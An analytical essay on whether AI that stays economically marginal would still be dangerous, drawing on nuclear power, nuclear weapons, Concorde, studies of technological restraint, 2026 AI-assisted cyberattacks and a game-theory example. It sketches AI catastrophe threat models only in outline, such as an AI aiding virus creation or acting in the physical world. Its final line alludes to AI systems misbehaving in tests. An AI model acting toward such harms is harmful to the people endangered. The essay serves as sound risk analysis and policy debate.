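*Can humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace?* surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, according to PR Newswire's *Will humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace?*. If such a war would kill 100 million people, a 5% chance over about 20 years amounts to 250,000 expected deaths a year, and a 1% chance to 50,000. Kharecha and Hansen estimated that reactors prevented 76,000 deaths a year in the 2000s, so fission saves more lives than it puts at risk if the superforecasters are right, but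 not if the experts are.

Some strategists think nuclear weapons have also prevented wars between great powers. Whether or not they are right, the weapons' effect on human life is far greater than spending on them would suggest. National accounts include what governments pay for the weapons but not the risk of war.

A technology's danger depends on everything people can do with it, and market share describes only one use. Power stations and bombs are different products, and a power reactor cannot explode like a bomb, so the small economic weight of nuclear power does not show that fission is safe. The uses of AI are harder to separate than those of fission, because a model that can find a security flaw in order to fix it can also find one for an attacker.

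### Why Concorde was harmless

Concorde was economically marginal too, and its only fatal accident killed 113 people. Its sonic boom annoyed far more people without endangering their lives. A crash could kill the people on board and some on the ground, so even the whole fleet of 14 aircraft could do far less damage than one nuclear warhead, which can destroy the centre of a city.

A technology's economic weight is roughly the number of units in use multiplied by what each is worth to its buyers. Its danger is that number multiplied by the harm each unit can do. A technology with few units in use can therefore still be dangerous if each one can do great harm.

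Concorde's makers would have removed the sonic boom if they could, because it drove customers away, whereas governments buy nuclear weapons for the destruction they threaten and don't expect any revenue from them. The American wartime project to build the first bombs cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of one year's national output, and didn't need to attract customers.

*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applies a similar distinction to AI. Past risks mostly grew with the amount built. For example, someone worried about nuclear waste would consider two power stations about twice as bad as one. But a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, keeping such systems as rare as reactors would not be enough to remove the danger.

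### AI in narrow use

The earlier formula for AI risk assumed that AI in narrow use causes no catastrophe. Without that assumption, it becomes:

risk = chance of arrival × (chance of wide use × danger in wide use + chance of narrow use × danger in narrow use)

Suppose a skeptic gives powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving and is certain that it would stay in narrow use. To reach the 0.12% risk that the skeptics of 2023 gave, the danger in narrow use would have to be:

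0.12% / 90% = 0.13%

The concerned group's forecasts implied a 22.7% risk once powerful AI exists. If AI in narrow use were only a twentieth as dangerous, the total risk would be about 1%, more than eight times the skeptics' figure. So even someone certain that AI will stay economically marginal needs a separate argument that a few capable systems would be safe.

Cyberattacks provide some evidence that harm can come before growth. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks using AI tools had risen markedly since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). World output showed no comparable jump. In October the IMF expected growth of 3.1% for 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025 (Kurtenbach, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). IMF economists thought the AI boom was offsetting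 some of the damage from expensive oil, so AI had some effect on output. But part of that boom is spending on chips and other equipment, which raises output whether or not the AI proves useful.

These attacks are only weak evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. The British agency said they were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier attacks, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The easy availability of AI also helped the attackers, many of whom used cheap open models. A technology can be widely available and still have little economic weight. A company that gives a model away may earn almost nothing from it, yet anyone with a suitable computer can use it in an attack.

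### The skeptics' reply about physical reach

A skeptic can answer that breaking into computers falls far short of causing human extinction. To kill everyone, an AI would have to act on the physical world in many places, including remote ones, and keep going after people began to resist. That would probably take robots, factories and power supplies, or control of armed forces. An AI that few organisations used would have none of these.

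This is a good argument about extinction, and the history of nuclear weapons supports it. Governments have held thousands of warheads since the 1950s, but even a full-scale nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The argument is much weaker for smaller catastrophes. An engineered virus could kill tens of millions of people by spreading from person to person, without any robots or factories. If an AI helped a small group make one, that AI might have no other users.

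How widely AI is deployed is also a poor measure of the physical damage it could do, because some organisations control far more destructive power than others. An air force might use AI to interpret warnings of a missile attack, for example. The contract might be worth a few million dollars, but an error could contribute to a decision to launch hundreds of warheads. Although the AI's small share of the economy would not reduce this danger, governments could do so by requiring people to confirm every warning independently.

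The better reason to expect economically marginal AI to be safe is that training advanced systems is expensive, and if customers lost interest, investors would probably stop paying for more capable ones. But this protects people only if the money runs out before dangerous AI exists. The skeptics themselves considered it fairly likely that powerful AI would arrive and few people would use it, and in that case someone would already have paid for the training.

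Governments could also fund AI in place of investors, as they funded nuclear weapons and Concorde. The novelist Ewan Morrison (2025), who thinks AI is failing commercially, writes that AI companies are turning to the military for money. If that is right, commercial failure could move AI towards more dangerous uses.

### The same history as evidence of restraint

Some people who want to slow AI down use this history as evidence that societies can hold a technology back. Katja Grace (2022) wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI* in response to people who feared AI but considered it futile or extreme to try to slow it. Grace lists valuable technologies that seem to have advanced or spread much more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. Concorde is not on the list, but nuclear energy is, along with genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and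 much medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects such cases under a stricter definition. Someone must have had reason to expect a large gain from a technology and passed it up because of harm that would not directly affect them. This excludes companies that drop a product because it costs too much.

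In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger applied the definition to nuclear power and found that some countries had resisted it and others had not. Germany is the strongest case. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, its government decided to close all its reactors. The reactors were already built, so high construction costs cannot explain the decision. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. The reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk was worth about $0.2 billion a year. In Italy, 94% of voters also rejected new reactors in 2011.

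The American case is less clear. Heninger blames safety regulation for making new reactors too expensive, and estimates the value that the country gave up as follows:

800 million megawatt-hours × $20 = $16 billion a year

Nuclear power supplies a fifth of American electricity. Heninger thinks it could be $20 cheaper than coal power under different rules, but the same method gives almost no saving over gas. Regulation also explains the rise in reactor costs better than it explains why orders stopped. Utilities that turned down reactors because they didn't need the electricity were not resisting a tempting technology.

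AI Impacts raises a related doubt about its own cases. Much of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power is cleaner air, which no company can sell. Society may therefore have given up a great deal by not making the switch, even if no single company would have gained much from it.

Restraint can also work through cost, if the public demands safety rules that make reactors unaffordable. To use American reactors as evidence, an advocate of restraint would have to show how many more of them utilities would have built without those rules.

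Concorde is a weaker precedent. Morrison cites it to argue that people can put the AI "genie" back in its bottle, noting that it left service in 2003 after a fatal crash. Morrison also mentions thalidomide, asbestos, human cloning and the battery-powered cabs that ran in London in 1897, and concludes that such technologies proved either too expensive or too dangerous. Expense and danger are very different reasons for abandoning a technology. The cabs were costly, unreliable and slower than horses, so nobody had to restrain them. Concorde flew again after the crash, and cost did more than danger to end its service.

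The American ban on supersonic flight over land was a real act of restraint, but it was easy to adopt. Congress had already ended funding for the American supersonic airliner, so the ban mainly hurt a foreign one that few airlines wanted.

### Whether AI would be as easy to restrain

According to Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), governments have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Unlike Concorde, these weapons offered something many governments wanted. Maas warns that the reasons for giving up a technology are often hard to establish. Sometimes officials thought it would not work or would cost too much, and sometimes they were fighting among themselves. Worries about risk, treaties or public opinion seem to have been the reason in only a few cases.

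Maas argues that people may also underestimate how common restraint is, because they remember the weapons that governments built and rarely hear of those that were planned but never built. This is plausible, but many of those weapons may have gone unbuilt because they were bad ideas.

According to Maas, restraint was easier when a technology was slow to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. These conditions are weaker or absent for AI, which already has paying customers and several competing developers. AI Impacts adds that inspectors can easily recognise a reactor under construction but might not be able to tell whether a data centre is training a new AI or updating a search engine.

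If AI did stay marginal, it would be easier to restrain, because fewer people would lose money from the restrictions. A technology's commercial success can also weaken restraint on other technologies. For example, AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* argues that the American government is rushing nuclear development to supply data centres, at the expense of safety.

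### When alarm keeps the risk low

If public opposition did hold reactors back, the nuclear industry stayed small partly because people took its dangers seriously. In that case, its small size is no reason to take the dangers of the next technology less seriously.

The same problem arises with forecasts. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody worries about it, but a 1% chance if worried people persuade companies and governments to adopt safeguards. A forecaster who expects the safeguards will correctly say 1%. If that forecast leads everyone to relax, and companies and governments drop the safeguards, the risk goes back up to 10%.

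One weakness in the skeptics' case in the 2023 debate is that it relied partly on companies and governments reacting to early signs of harm. That lowers the risk only if somebody raises the alarm and others listen.

A simple game from Grace shows how believing in a danger can reduce that danger. Two sides each decide whether to build a powerful AI, and a side that builds gives up 1 unit. If either builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose 10. If there is no disaster and only one side has built, that side takes 10 from the other. The table gives the average result for one side.

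| | Other side holds back | Other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| This side holds back | 0 | −10 |
| This side builds | −1 | −6 |

Each side does best by copying the other, so both can hold back if each trusts the other to. If the chance of disaster is p, a side that builds alone gets 9 − 20p on average, which is negative when p is above 45%. Below 45%, each side gains by building, whatever the other does.

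Suppose both sides believe the chance of disaster is 30%, and a convincing warning raises their estimate to 50%. They can now agree to hold back, and no disaster happens. If they later take the absence of a disaster as evidence that the warning was exaggerated, they will build after all. Grace made up the payoffs, so the 45% threshold can't be applied to the real world.

None of this proves that a particular alarm is justified, since people can credit a warning with preventing a disaster that was never going to happen. Looking at what happened to those who ignored the warning can help show whether it was needed. Some countries did little to prepare their computers for the year 2000 and still had few serious failures, which suggests that part of the effort elsewhere was unnecessary. Nobody could make that comparison for an AI catastrophe that affected the whole world, so estimates of the risk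 without safeguards have to rely on other evidence, such as how AI systems behave in tests when nobody stops them.
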